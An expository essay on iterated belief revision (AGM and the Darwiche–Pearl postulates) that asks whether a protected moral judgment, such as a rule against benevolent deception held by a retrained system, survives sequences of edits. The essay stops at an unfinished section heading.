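# Iterated belief revision and whether protected moral judgments survive repeated updates

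## One-step belief revision and the ordering it leaves unrevised

Belief revision is the study of how a body of beliefs should change to accommodate a new sentence. The field, shared by logicians, philosophers and computer scientists, took its present form in the mid-1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it to programmers' procedures for updating databases and to philosophers' attempts, especially Isaac Levi's, to say what a rational change of mind requires. Most of the classical theory deals with one change at a time, while iterated belief revision deals with sequences in which each change starts from the result of the previous one.

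The sequence of revisions matters when someone wants a particular belief to last. A system (a person, a hospital's code of conduct, an AI model that its developer retrains every few months) may hold a moral judgment that someone wants to protect while correcting the judgments around it. Even if no single correction contradicts the protected judgment, whether it survives fifty corrections depends on how the system's priorities change along the way. The one-step theory explains almost nothing about how those priorities change.

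### The AGM postulates

In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson gave the one-step theory the form that most later work builds on. The theory is called AGM, after their initials. In it, a belief set is a set of sentences that contains all of its own logical consequences. Nobody believes all the consequences of her beliefs, so Levi proposed reading a belief set as the sentences someone is committed to believing.

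Belief sets change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence and whatever else must go so that the remaining sentences don't imply it. Revision adds a sentence and keeps the set consistent, which may require removing others. The discussion below covers only revision, and "edit" means the sentence that a revision makes the system accept.

Logic alone does not determine which beliefs a revision removes. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, adapt a textbook illustration. Someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. Then she learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Dropping any one of the three old beliefs would restore consistency, and nothing in their logical form favours one over another. AGM's construction starts with the largest parts of the old belief set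 that are compatible with the new belief. A selection function picks the best of these parts, and the revised set keeps what they have in common and adds the new belief. The theory requires a standard for which parts are best but does not supply one.

What the theory does supply is a list of conditions on the outcome, the rationality postulates. There are eight in the version that Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, sets out. In words:

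| Postulate | Condition on the revised belief set |
|---|---|
| Closure | It contains all its own logical consequences. |
| Success | It contains the edit. |
| Inclusion | It contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs plus the edit. |
| Preservation | If the edit is consistent with everything held, nothing held is lost. |
| Consistency | It is consistent whenever the edit is. |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent edits lead to the same belief set. |
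| Superexpansion | Revising by "A and B" yields nothing beyond what comes from revising by A and then simply adding B. |
| Subexpansion | If B is consistent with the result of revising by A, revising by "A and B" yields at least what comes from revising by A and then adding B. |

Most of the later argument relies on two of these postulates. One is Success, which requires the system to hold every edit immediately after making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most controversial of the basic postulates, since a person may reasonably find some statements so implausible that nothing could make her accept them. If an edit denies a protected judgment, the system loses that judgment after one step, however firmly it held it before. AGM can therefore protect a judgment only against edits that don't deny it.

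Preservation requires that an edit consistent with everything held, taken together, removes nothing that is held. Many texts use the name Vacuity for this condition together with its companion, Inclusion. Aravanis points out that the two conditions reduce such a revision to plain addition. But an edit can be compatible with the protected judgment and still clash with another judgment the system has picked up in the meantime, and then Preservation does not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a revision operation that satisfies the AGM postulates and yet, whenever an edit contradicts the existing beliefs, discards all of them and keeps only the edit and its consequences. The postulates alone therefore guarantee very little for a protected judgment once an edit clashes with anything in the belief set.

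### Worlds, the plausibility ordering and the standing example

A version of the theory that is easier to picture uses worlds instead of sentences. A world assigns true or false to every sentence under discussion. For the example used throughout, let *p* be "deceiving a person for her own good is wrong" and let *q* be "telling a comforting falsehood to a dying patient is wrong". The four worlds are 11, 10, 01 and 00, with the value of *p* written first. In 10, *p* is true and *q* is false.

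The example works only if *p* is read as a general rule that can have exceptions. On another natural reading, *p* implies *q*, because a comforting falsehood is a deception for the patient's own good. With exceptions allowed, world 10 represents the view of someone who accepts the rule but exempts the deathbed. World 01 represents the view of someone who rejects the rule but condemns this falsehood on other grounds, perhaps because the dying have affairs to settle. *p* and *q* are logically independent, so any connection between them must be added as a further sentence.

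A plausibility ordering ranks the worlds into levels, the most plausible first, with ties allowed. The starting state is

11 10 | 01 00

where the bar separates the levels. A system holds a judgment when the judgment is true in all the most plausible worlds. Here those are 11 and 10, so the system holds *p* and has no view on *q*. It regards both outlooks that reject the rule as less plausible, equally so.

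This way of treating moral judgments makes several assumptions. Moral sentences must combine with "not", "and" and "or" as factual ones do. This does not require moral facts, because a sceptic can read "true in a world" as "accepted in a consistent moral outlook". A judgment must be either held or not held, with differences of degree represented only by the levels. An edit must also count as a correction about a fixed matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates revision, which responds to new information about an unchanged world, from updating, which responds to a change in the world itself. A statute changes the law when it comes into force, but most people do not think that deception became wrong on a particular date.

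The link with norms is older than AGM, since Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked together on changes in legal codes. Later authors who applied AGM to norms still had to modify it a fair amount. Governatori and Rotolo, for example, added an explicit representation of time to their model of legislation to handle retroactive law. The need for such changes is some reason for caution about how far the formal results apply to people's actual moral judgments.

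Now the rule for revision. Katsuno and Mendelzon showed in 1991 that the postulates amount to a simple instruction: after an edit, the system holds whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that satisfy the edit. Write [A] for the set of worlds in which A is true, K for the old belief set and K ∗ A for the revised one. Then

[K ∗ A] = min([A], ≤)

where ≤ is the plausibility ordering and min picks out the most plausible members of a set. The ordering has to fit the beliefs, in the sense that its top level contains exactly the worlds in which everything in K is true.

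Worlds 10 and 00 satisfy the edit ¬*q*, "telling a comforting falsehood to a dying patient is not wrong". Of these, only 10 is on the top level, so the new top level is 10 alone. The system now holds *p* and ¬*q*, which keeps the rule but makes the deathbed case an exception. Preservation would have given the same result, because ¬*q* contradicted nothing the system held. If the edit had been ¬*p*, the satisfying worlds would have been 01 and 00, which are tied on the lower level, so the system would have rejected the rule and held no view on the case.

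The rule obeys the postulates. Success holds because every world the rule selects satisfies the edit. Preservation holds because the rule selects exactly the top-level worlds that satisfy the edit, if there are any, so whatever was true across the old top level is still true across the new one. The last two postulates in the table hold because, if some of the best A-worlds are also B-worlds, they are the best worlds for "A and B".

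Conversely, every operation that satisfies the eight postulates comes from some ordering of worlds. Revising by a sentence that is true in only two worlds reveals how the ordering ranks them. If only one world remains possible afterwards, it is the more plausible one, and if both remain, they tie. The ordering therefore determines how a system would respond to any single edit. Katsuno and Mendelzon worked with finitely many basic sentences, as the example does. Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) extend the approach to all logics with a classical model-theoretic semantics, so the result does not depend on the language being small.

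### Entrenchment

The ordering determines which beliefs to give up when some must go, so it also determines each judgment's entrenchment, meaning how hard it is to dislodge. A judgment is more entrenched the further down the levels one must go, starting from the most plausible, to find a world where it is false.

In the starting state, *q* fails at 10, on the first level. The system does not hold judgments that fail on the first level, and their entrenchment is the lowest possible. The rule *p* and the judgment "*p* or *q*", which is false only in 00, both first fail on the second level, so they are equally entrenched even though "*p* or *q*" is weaker. A tautology such as "*p* or not *p*" fails nowhere and outranks everything else.

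Gärdenfors introduced entrenchment as a separate ranking of sentences with its own postulates, which also hold when the ranking is derived from the ordering of worlds. If A implies B, then B is at least as entrenched as A, because A is false in every world where B is false. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct, because it is false in every world where either conjunct is false. A system that holds a moral rule firmly and an exception to it weakly therefore holds their conjunction only as firmly as the exception.

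Peppas and Williams (1995), in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, give the condition for recovering revision from entrenchment. Unless A is a contradiction, the system holds B after the edit A exactly when "not A, or B" is more entrenched than "not A". Going from the most plausible worlds to the least, "not A" first fails at the most plausible A-worlds, and "not A, or B" first fails at the most plausible worlds where A is true and B is false. So the second sentence is more entrenched exactly when all the most plausible A-worlds are B-worlds, which is Katsuno and Mendelzon's rule.

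Gärdenfors intended more entrenched beliefs to be those with more explanatory power or more use in inquiry and deliberation, so laws of nature would normally be harder to give up than single observations. For the same sort of reason, one might expect a general moral rule to be harder to give up than a verdict on a single case, but the formal theory guarantees neither result. It allows any ordering that fits the beliefs, including one in which the verdict is more entrenched than the rule. Almeida and Casals count this among the field's practical problems, because AGM requires a preference structure such as entrenchment but offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts.

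### What the postulates leave open

After the edit ¬*q* the top level of the standing example is 10. Where do the other three worlds go? Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, observe that the postulates fix the most plausible worlds after a revision and place no restriction on the rest of the ordering. Worlds 11, 01 and 00 can therefore stand below 10 in any arrangement, ties included, and there are thirteen of those. Consider two systems that both began in the starting state, both accepted ¬*q*, and completed the ordering differently:

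System X: 10 | 11 | 01 00

System Y: 10 | 00 | 11 | 01

X and Y hold the same judgments. Both accept the rule against benevolent deception but make an exception for the deathbed, and they agree on every other sentence built from *p* and *q*.

In the second edit, someone argues that the exception is unprincipled because a comforting falsehood to a dying patient is a deception for her own good, so the rule and the case must be accepted or rejected together. In symbols, the edit is *p* ↔ *q*, which is true in worlds 11 and 00. It is compatible with *p*, since both are true in world 11, but not with *p* and ¬*q* together, so Preservation does not apply. Either *p* or ¬*q* must be given up, and the ordering determines which.

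| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Held after the edit ¬*q* | *p*, ¬*q* | *p*, ¬*q* |
| Level where *p* first fails | 3 | 2 |
| Level where ¬*q* first fails | 2 | 3 |
| Most plausible world where *p* ↔ *q* is true | 11 | 00 |
| Held after the edit *p* ↔ *q* | *p*, *q* | ¬*p*, ¬*q* |

X keeps the rule and withdraws the exception, while Y keeps the exception and concludes that deceiving people for their own good is not wrong in general either. Both satisfy the AGM postulates at both steps. Of the thirteen possible completions, five lead to X's verdict on *p* and five to Y's. The remaining three put 11 and 00 on the same level, so the system ends with no view on the rule. One of these, the flat completion 10 | 11 01 00, behaves like the operation that discards all earlier beliefs when new information contradicts them.

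This freedom allows two first edits with the same content to leave different orderings, as Booth and Meyer show with an example. They start from a state where the system holds only "*p* or *q*", and compare revising by *p* with revising by ¬¬*p*, the same claim in other words. Both revisions must put 11 and 10 on top. The postulates, in the form that Darwiche and Pearl later gave them, still permit the ordering 11 10 | 01 | 00 after one wording and 11 10 | 00 | 01 after the other. If the next edit is ¬*p*, the system ends up holding *q* in the first case and ¬*q* in the second. Booth and Meyer treat this as a defect and add a postulate to rule it out.

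The trouble arises because AGM attaches an ordering to each belief set separately. As Booth and Meyer point out in *Belief Change*, the orderings before and after an edit can therefore be almost unrelated, and earlier revisions do not affect the result. In the mid-1990s, researchers began to see that a theory of repeated revision has to operate on the system's state, which is richer than a belief set. The state is everything that determines what the system holds and how it will respond to the next edit. Moving from belief sets to states also turned out to repair an inconsistency. In the example, the state is the plausibility ordering. An operator is a rule that takes a state and an edit and returns the next state, with all its levels filled in.

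X and Y currently hold the same beliefs, but their orderings lead them to answer some hypothetical questions differently. If asked whether it is wrong to deceive a person for her own good, supposing that the rule and the case stand or fall together, X would say yes and Y would say no. Booth and Meyer call such answers conditional beliefs, and a system's ordering determines all of them.

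## What it means for a moral judgment to stay protected

Systems X and Y both hold the rule against benevolent deception after the edit ¬*q*, but after one more edit only X still holds it. The fact that a system holds a judgment *p* is therefore poor evidence that it will keep holding it. Plausibility orderings allow four grades of protection, each implying the ones before it: a judgment can be held, more entrenched than named rivals, fully protected, or irrevocable.

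### Held, and ahead of a named rival

Being held is what logicians usually mean by belief, as in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026), and it places no condition on the lower levels. Consider the ordering

11 | 01 | 10 | 00

This system holds both *p* and *q*. Someone then persuades it that the two can't both be right, because they rest on incompatible accounts of what makes deception wrong. The edit is "not both *p* and *q*", which excludes world 11. Of the three remaining worlds, 01 is the most plausible, so the system keeps its verdict on the deathbed (*q*) and rejects the rule (*p*). The edit was compatible with *p*, since *p* and the edit are both true in world 10. Preservation didn't protect *p*, because the edit contradicts the combination of *p* and *q* that the system held.

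The system can lose a correct judgment even when the edit is correct. Suppose 10 is the correct outlook, so the rule is sound and the deathbed is a genuine exception. Then *p* and the edit are both correct, but the system gives up *p* when it accepts the edit. *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* (van Benthem and Smets, 2015) gives a three-world example with the same structure, in which a true announcement destroys an agent's true belief. The agent had been right for the wrong reason, since the world she found most plausible was not the actual one.

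In the ordering above, *p* first fails on the second level and *q* on the third, so *q* is more entrenched. The next grade of protection requires *p* to be more entrenched than a particular rival. *p* is more entrenched than *q* if and only if the system holds *p* after the edit "not both *p* and *q*". The most plausible worlds that satisfy this edit are the first worlds, going down the levels, in which either judgment fails. *p* is true in all of these worlds if *q* fails earlier, but false in at least one if *p* fails earlier or at the same level.

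Two basic sentences are too few to show this grade on its own. If a system holds both *p* and *q*, and *q* fails first, it must fail at world 10, which then lies above both worlds where *p* is false. That already makes *p* fully protected. So let *r* be a third judgment, "doctors should always spare their patients avoidable distress", and write its value last:

111 | 101 | 011 | 110 100 010 001 000

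The system holds all three judgments. *q* first fails on the second level, *p* on the third and *r* on the fourth. After the edit "not both *p* and *q*", the most plausible remaining world is 101, where only *q* is false, so the system keeps the rule *p* and gives up the deathbed verdict *q*. If the edit had been "not both *p* and *r*", because sparing distress sometimes requires deception, the most plausible remaining world would have been 011, where only *p* is false, and the system would have given up the rule. Anyone who relies on this grade of protection has to know in advance which judgments *p* will conflict with.

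### Full protection

A judgment is fully protected when every world in which it is true is more plausible than every world in which it is false. The standing example began in such a state:

11 10 | 01 00

A judgment *p* is fully protected exactly when it is more entrenched than every judgment it doesn't imply. If *p* doesn't imply a judgment, that judgment is false in some *p*-world. Under full protection, every *p*-world comes before the first world where *p* is false, so the judgment is less entrenched than *p*. For the converse, suppose *p* is more entrenched than every judgment it doesn't imply, and take any *p*-world. *p* doesn't imply the judgment that is false only in that world, so *p* is more entrenched than that judgment. The world therefore comes before every world where *p* is false.

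There is a second description in terms of edits, and it is the one that matters for protection in practice:

**A judgment *p* is fully protected exactly when the system still holds it after any single compatible edit.**

*Proof.* Suppose *p* is fully protected, and let A be a compatible edit. Then A is true in at least one *p*-world, *v*. Every world where A is true and *p* false is less plausible than *v*, so none of them is among the most plausible A-worlds. *p* is therefore true in all the most plausible A-worlds, and the system holds it. Now suppose *p* is not fully protected. Then there are a *p*-world *v* and a world *w* where *p* is false, with *w* at least as plausible as *v*. Let A be the sentence true in *v* and *w* only. It is compatible with *p* because of *v*, but *w* is among its most plausible worlds, so the system does not hold *p* after A. ∎

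The second half of the proof uses an edit that is true in exactly two worlds, as Booth and Meyer do in several of their own proofs. For the fragile ordering 11 | 01 | 10 | 00, those worlds are 10 and 01, and the edit is "exactly one of *p* and *q* is right". The proof holds even if such edits would be unnatural to teach. A developer who knows that certain edits will never arise can manage with less than full protection.

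In dynamic epistemic logic, which models learning as a change to a whole model of what agents know and believe, this notion is called "strong belief". Van Benthem and Smets say that an agent strongly believes a proposition if she considers it possible and, among the worlds her knowledge leaves open, every world where it is true is strictly more plausible than every world where it is false. With one agent and every world left open, strong belief is the same as full protection. Logicians illustrate it with the presumption of innocence, under which jurors should begin a trial believing the accused innocent and give up that belief only for evidence that contradicts it.

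A trial, however, involves a series of edits. Suppose the jurors learn that the killer was in the house, that the killer was left-handed, and that the accused was the only left-handed person there. Any two of these facts are compatible with innocence, but all three together are not. The theorem covers only one edit, and it guarantees only that the system still holds *p* afterwards. Whether *p* is still fully protected for the next edit depends on how the operator fills in the lower levels.

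Strong belief also differs from what van Benthem and Smets call safe belief. A belief is safe at the actual world if it is true there and in every world at least as plausible, and a safe belief about plain matters of fact survives any true information. In 11 | 01 | 10 | 00, *p* is safe if 11 is the correct outlook and unsafe if 10 is. People who disagree about the ethics of the deathbed will therefore disagree about whether the system's belief in the rule is safe, even if they can see the entire ordering. Full protection is easier to check, because someone with no moral view at all can determine it from the ordering alone. Since it doesn't depend on which outlook is correct, a false judgment can be fully protected as readily as a true one.

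### Irrevocable judgments

A fully protected judgment still falls to the edit ¬*p*, because the ordering still contains worlds where *p* is false. An irrevocable judgment has no such worlds left:

11 10

Here 01 and 00 are missing from the ordering. *p* now holds everywhere in it, so *p* is as entrenched as a tautology. The term comes from Segerberg's *Irrevocable Belief Revision in Dynamic Doxastic Logic* (1998). Segerberg found the model interesting partly because it captures features of suppositional reasoning, in which a person keeps a supposition fixed for as long as the reasoning lasts. Fermé's *Irrevocable belief revision and epistemic entrenchment* (2000) recast the idea in terms of an entrenchment relation.

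Making a judgment *p* irrevocable takes a system outside the AGM theory. The edit ¬*p* is logically consistent, but no world in the ordering satisfies it. If the system refuses the edit, it violates Success. If it applies the usual rule anyway, it has no worlds left to rule out any sentence, so it accepts every sentence and violates Consistency. Van Benthem and Smets describe an operation that causes this situation. A public announcement, in their sense, deletes the worlds where the announced sentence is false, and no later revision can bring them back. For this reason, they introduce softer operations that only reorder worlds.

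Some revision operators produce irrevocable judgments, such as one Booth and Meyer mention that Hans Rott calls radical revision, which accepts new information with "maximal, irremediable entrenchment". The three rules compared below, natural, lexicographic and restrained revision, only rearrange worlds, so they can't make a judgment irrevocable. The most they can provide is full protection.

The three operators also can't produce every form of protection. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, asks which states each operator can reach by some sequence of edits. He calls an operator dogmatic if it can always reach a two-level state with any chosen worlds on top and all others tied below, as in 11 10 | 01 00. None of the three is dogmatic, because they split levels but never merge them. Once a system ranks 11 above 10, no sequence of edits will make those worlds tie again. The system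 can still fully protect *p* in an ordering such as 11 | 10 | 01 | 00, but it then also prefers one of the two outlooks that accept the rule to the other.

### Four test sequences

Whether entrenchment persists under an operator depends on what counts as persistence and on which updates follow. X and Y both began with *p* fully protected, and both accepted ¬*q*. In X, whose ordering is now 10 | 11 | 01 00, *p* is still fully protected. In Y, whose ordering is now 10 | 00 | 11 | 01, the system still holds *p*, but *p* is less entrenched than ¬*q*. Entrenchment therefore persisted in both if the system only has to keep holding *p*, but only in X if *p* has to stay fully protected. Y would keep *p* through any number of updates that are true in world 10, but would lose it after an update with *p* ↔ *q*. A claim about persistence therefore has to specify a grade of protection and a sequence of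 updates. Four sequences will serve as tests.

| Name | Edits, in order | Relation to *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent sequence | For example "*p* or *q*", then "not both *p* and *q*" | Some world makes *p* and all the edits true |
| Two-panel sequence | "If *p* then *q*", then "not *q*", repeated | Each edit is compatible with *p*, but together they contradict it |
| Lapse and repair | "Not *p*", then *p*, then a compatible edit | The first edit contradicts *p* and the second reaffirms it |
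| New lesson | *p* for the first time, then an edit on an unrelated matter | *p* has had no earlier protection |

In the consistent sequence, someone persuades the system that at least one of its two condemnations of deception is sound, and later that at most one is. The outlook that keeps the rule and exempts the deathbed satisfies both edits, so the system can accept them without giving up *p*. But 01, which drops the rule and keeps the deathbed condemnation, also satisfies both, and the edits don't determine which condemnation to give up. A longer series of corrections also counts as consistent if a person could accept all of them together and keep the rule. If a system loses *p* on such a sequence, the cause is the ordering rather than the content of the edits.

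In an example of the two-panel sequence, a hospital might retrain its advisory system on the findings of two committees. One argues that anyone who condemns benevolent deception in general must also condemn it at the deathbed. The other, made up of palliative-care staff, finds that telling a dying patient a comforting falsehood is not wrong. Neither committee rejects the rule against benevolent deception. The sequence is separately compatible because each edit is compatible with the rule on its own, but both edits are true only in world 00, where the rule is false.

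Booth and Meyer discuss a factual case of the same form. Visitors to a wildlife park see that a distant creature is red, and a local expert tells them that if it is red, it is a bird. When the creature comes closer, they see that it is clearly not a bird. Booth and Meyer think the visitors should trust their first observation and still believe that the creature is red. The moral counterpart would be to keep the rule and give up the first committee's conditional.

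Repeated updates make this a problem under any operator. A system that holds *p* just after the update "if *p* then *q*" must also hold *q*, and if it holds *p* just after the update "not *q*", it must hold ¬*q*. So a system that always keeps the rule must reverse its verdict on the deathbed case with every edit. It can stop changing only at 00 (*p* and *q* both false), where both committees' findings are already true and repeating them removes nothing. Fully protecting one judgment can therefore keep a related judgment from ever settling.

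In the lapse-and-repair history, a badly prepared training run teaches the system that deceiving people for their own good is acceptable, the developer notices and teaches the rule again, and ordinary corrections then resume. The Success postulate guarantees that under every AGM operator the system loses *p* in the first step and regains it in the second. Only the third edit tests whether the reaffirmation restored the old entrenchment or just the judgment itself. The fragile ordering 11 | 01 | 10 | 00 can result from such a history, since natural revision by ¬*p* and then *p* produces it from the fully protected ordering 11 | 10 | 01 | 00.

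The new lesson concerns a judgment with no history. Let *s* be "charging patients for missed appointments is wrong". The system holds *s* and has no view on deception. Its developer teaches it *p*, and later teaches it that the charges are acceptable after all. Nothing about appointment fees bears on deception, so one would expect the system to keep *p*. But Success guarantees only that the system holds *p* immediately after the lesson. With the value of *s* written second, the ordering at that point could be

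11 | 01 | 10 00

and the edit ¬*s* then leaves 10 and 00 tied at the top. The system does not come to reject the rule, as it did in the fragile ordering, but it no longer has any view on it.

This case follows a factual example from Darwiche and Pearl that Booth and Meyer take up. An animal appears to be a bird, a closer look shows that it is red, and an expert then establishes that it is not a bird. Most people would still believe that it is red. Here the belief worth keeping is the one acquired just before the last edit, whereas in the wildlife park it was the oldest of the three. An operator that always favoured older information, or always favoured newer, would get one of the two cases wrong.

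## The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

AGM does not constrain the lower levels of the ordering, so a system can lose a judgment through edits unrelated to it. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020), in *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision*, retell an example that the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl used to show this. Someone meets a woman who sounds smart and looks rich, and he believes she is both. If he learned that she was not smart, he would still believe that she was rich. He then gets evidence that she is not smart, and later learns that the evidence was wrong. AGM permits him to stop believing that she is rich, although nothing he learned concerned her money.

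Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, added four postulates to AGM to exclude such results. Most later work on repeated revision builds on these postulates or disputes them. They provide some guarantees for a protected moral judgment, but they do not determine whether it survives a long series of compatible edits.

### The four postulates and their conditions on the ordering

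S stands for a state, S ∗ A for the state after edit A, and Bel(S) for everything the system holds in S. "B ⊨ A" means B implies A. In each postulate, A is the earlier edit and B is the later one.

| | In symbols | In words | Moral example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If B ⊨ A, then Bel((S ∗ A) ∗ B) = Bel(S ∗ B) | If the later edit implies the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference to what the system finally holds. | Teaching "*p* or *q*" and then *q* leads to the same judgments as teaching only *q*. |
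| C2 | If B ⊨ ¬A, then Bel((S ∗ A) ∗ B) = Bel(S ∗ B) | If the later edit contradicts the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference to what the system finally holds. | Teaching ¬*q* and then *q* leads to the same judgments as teaching only *q*. |
| C3 | If A ∈ Bel(S ∗ B), then A ∈ Bel((S ∗ A) ∗ B) | If the system would hold A after B alone, it holds A after A and then B. | A system that would keep the rule *p* on learning ¬*q* also keeps it if a lesson in *p* comes first. |
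| C4 | If ¬A ∉ Bel(S ∗ B), then ¬A ∉ Bel((S ∗ A) ∗ B) | If B alone would not make the system hold ¬A, then A followed by B does not either. | If learning ¬*q* would not make a system reject *p*, it does not do so after a lesson in *p*. |

Each postulate corresponds to a condition on how the edit A may change the ordering. Let v ≤ w mean that world v is at least as plausible as world w before the edit, and v < w that v is strictly more plausible. The signs ≤′ and <′ mean the same for the ordering after the edit.

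| | Worlds compared | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CR1 | A is true in both v and w | v ≤′ w if and only if v ≤ w |
| CR2 | A is false in both v and w | v ≤′ w if and only if v ≤ w |
| CR3 | A is true in v and false in w | If v < w, then v <′ w |
| CR4 | A is true in v and false in w | If v ≤ w, then v ≤′ w |

An edit therefore preserves the order among the worlds that satisfy it and the order among the worlds that violate it. The only change it may make is to raise satisfying worlds relative to violating ones.

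**Representation theorem.** *Suppose an operator satisfies the AGM postulates, restated for states. Then it satisfies C1 exactly when its orderings satisfy CR1, and the same holds for C2 and CR2, C3 and CR3, and C4 and CR4.*

The proof relies on edits that are true in exactly two worlds. For C2, suppose CR2 holds and B implies ¬A. Then A is false in every B-world, so the edit A leaves the order among those worlds unchanged, and the most plausible B-worlds are the same with or without it. Conversely, pick any two worlds where A is false, and let B be the sentence true in those two only. What the system holds after B shows how it ranks the pair. C2 requires this to be the same whether or not A came first, so A cannot have altered their ranking. The argument for C1 is the same with "true" in place of "false". For C3, suppose the system would hold A after B alone. Then some B-world where A is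 true is strictly more plausible than every B-world where A is false, and CR3 ensures that it remains so after the edit A. The converse again uses a two-world edit, and C4 differs only in allowing ties.

None of the four conditions follows from the others. *Darwiche & Pearl (1997)*, a formalisation of the paper for a proof assistant, contains a small countermodel for each. In the one for CR2, with its worlds relabelled to match the standing example, the edit ¬*q* turns the ordering

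11 | 10 01 | 00

into

10 | 01 00 | 11

The system held *p* and *q*, and it now holds *p* and ¬*q*. Those beliefs look unobjectionable, but 01 now ranks above 11, although both violate the edit. If the developer decides the lesson was a mistake and teaches *q* again, the system moves to 01 and rejects *p*, the rule against benevolent deception, only because the developer taught it a verdict about the deathbed case and then retracted it. C2 excludes this, as it excludes the strange change of mind about the woman's money.

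Under the four conditions, an edit can break full protection of a judgment *p* in only one way. At the start, every *p*-world ranks above every world where *p* is false. CR1 preserves this order for pairs of worlds that both satisfy the edit, CR2 for pairs that both violate it, and CR3 for pairs in which only the *p*-world satisfies it. In the remaining pairs, the *p*-world violates the edit and the world where *p* is false satisfies it, and the conditions allow these two to change places. There are no such pairs if the edit implies *p* or follows from it. Reaffirming *p*, teaching "*p* and not *q*" and teaching "*p* or *q*" therefore preserve full protection under every operator that satisfies C1 to C4. With any other edit, some of these operators will destroy full protection, even if the system still holds *p* for now.

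### From belief sets to states

Darwiche and Pearl first published the postulates in 1994, as conditions on belief sets. Freund and Lehmann (1994) proved in *Belief revision and rational inference* that C2 contradicts AGM in this form. Let A be a contradiction and B a tautology. Since B implies ¬A, C2 requires that revising by A and then by B give the same result as revising by B alone. Revising by a contradiction turns every belief set into the set of all sentences, so revising by A and then by B gives the same result from any starting point. But revising a consistent belief set by a tautology changes nothing, so all consistent belief sets would have to be identical.

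The problem arises even when no edit is itself a contradiction. Suppose one system holds *q* and has no view on *p*, while another holds *p* and has no view on *q*. Both learn "*p* and *q*". This is consistent with what each holds, so AGM simply adds it. The two belief sets are now equal. Both systems then learn that *p* and *q* are not both right. This contradicts the previous edit, so C2 requires each system to respond as if that edit had never happened. The first system should keep *q* and reject *p*, and the second should do the reverse. In the original AGM theory, however, the belief set and the edit together determine the result, so two systems with the same belief set must respond alike.

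Lehmann discussed the inconsistency again in a 1995 paper, and according to Aravanis and colleagues, the 1997 version was partly a response to him. That version makes revision an operation on states. The two systems above then cause no difficulty, because 01 comes second in one ordering and 10 comes second in the other. Nayak, Pagnucco and Peppas found another repair, which keeps belief sets but allows the revision function itself to change as new evidence comes in. *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision* (Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki, 2008) adopts this repair.

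Freund and Lehmann took the opposite view, reading AGM as a theory in which beliefs change but the method of revising them stays fixed, much as a physicist's methodological principles survive the result of a new experiment. They proposed a postulate, K∗9, under which the outcome of an edit that contradicts the current beliefs doesn't depend on those beliefs. The system discards them and adopts the edit, along with whatever the system's default assumptions attach to it.

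This could make a moral judgment very safe. Suppose the system holds *p* and its defaults rank every *p*-world above every other world. An edit compatible with *p* then either adds to what the system holds or sends it back to defaults that favour *p*, so *p* survives any number of such edits. But teaching cannot alter the defaults, so the developer cannot give the same protection to a judgment they think of later, or remove it from a mistaken judgment that had it from the start. Freund and Lehmann accepted that default assumptions must also change, on a longer time scale, but their theory does not cover that change.

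### Why the postulates do not settle persistence

C1 to C4 leave the survival of *p* open if two operators satisfy all four but disagree about *p* after the same edits from the same state. Natural revision, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 1993, moves the most plausible worlds that satisfy the edit to the top and keeps the other worlds in their old order. Lexicographic revision moves all the worlds that satisfy the edit above all those that violate it, and keeps the old order within each group.

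Natural revision satisfies CR1 because the worlds it promotes already ranked above the other satisfying worlds. It satisfies CR2 because it never reorders the violating worlds, and CR3 and CR4 because no satisfying world ever moves down relative to a violating one. Lexicographic revision satisfies CR1 and CR2 by definition, and CR3 and CR4 because it places every satisfying world strictly above every violating one.

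Both operators now start from 11 10 | 01 00, where *p* is fully protected, and receive the two-panel sequence, "if *p* then *q*" followed by ¬*q*. Natural revision produces

11 | 10 | 01 00, and then 10 | 11 | 01 00

while lexicographic revision produces

11 | 01 00 | 10, and then 00 | 10 | 11 | 01

After two edits, the system using natural revision holds *p* and the one using lexicographic revision holds ¬*p*. If the committees keep repeating their findings, natural revision alternates between 11 and 10 and so always keeps *p*, while lexicographic revision stays at 00.

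None of the four postulates applies to this pair of edits. C1 would apply if ¬*q* implied "if *p* then *q*", but in world 10 ¬*q* is true and the conditional is false. C2 would apply if the two contradicted each other, but both are true in 00. C3 applies only if the system would hold "if *p* then *q*" after ¬*q* alone, and C4 only if it would not hold the negation. After ¬*q* alone, the system would be at 10, where the conditional is false, so it would hold the negation and neither postulate applies. Whether *p* survives depends on whether the edit "if *p* then *q*" lifts 00 above 10. The ordering conditions leave this open, since 10 is a *p*-world that violates the conditional and 00 is a world without *p* that satisfies it.

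The postulates do narrow the possibilities considerably. After the single edit ¬*q* in the standing example, AGM allowed thirteen ways to complete the ordering. CR2 now requires 11 to stay above 01, and CR4 requires 00 to be at least as plausible as 01. Only four completions remain:

Natural revision (System X): 10 | 11 | 01 00

Restrained revision: 10 | 11 | 00 | 01

Darwiche and Pearl's numerical operator: 10 | 11 00 | 01

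Lexicographic revision (System Y): 10 | 00 | 11 | 01

The Darwiche–Pearl postulates rule out the flat completion, in which the system loses all its earlier priorities. But they still allow every outcome for the rule that AGM permitted. When the edit *p* ↔ *q* follows, natural and restrained revision keep the rule, lexicographic revision rejects it, and the numerical operator leaves the system neither accepting nor rejecting it.

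Darwiche and Pearl argued against one of these operators, natural revision. Booth and Meyer think those arguments support a smaller class of operators than the four postulates define. In *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Booth and Chandler (2018) describe the postulates as baseline principles that later authors have supplemented in different ways. Whether *p* will last depends on which supplementary principles are adopted.

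### A numerical operator that erodes protection slowly

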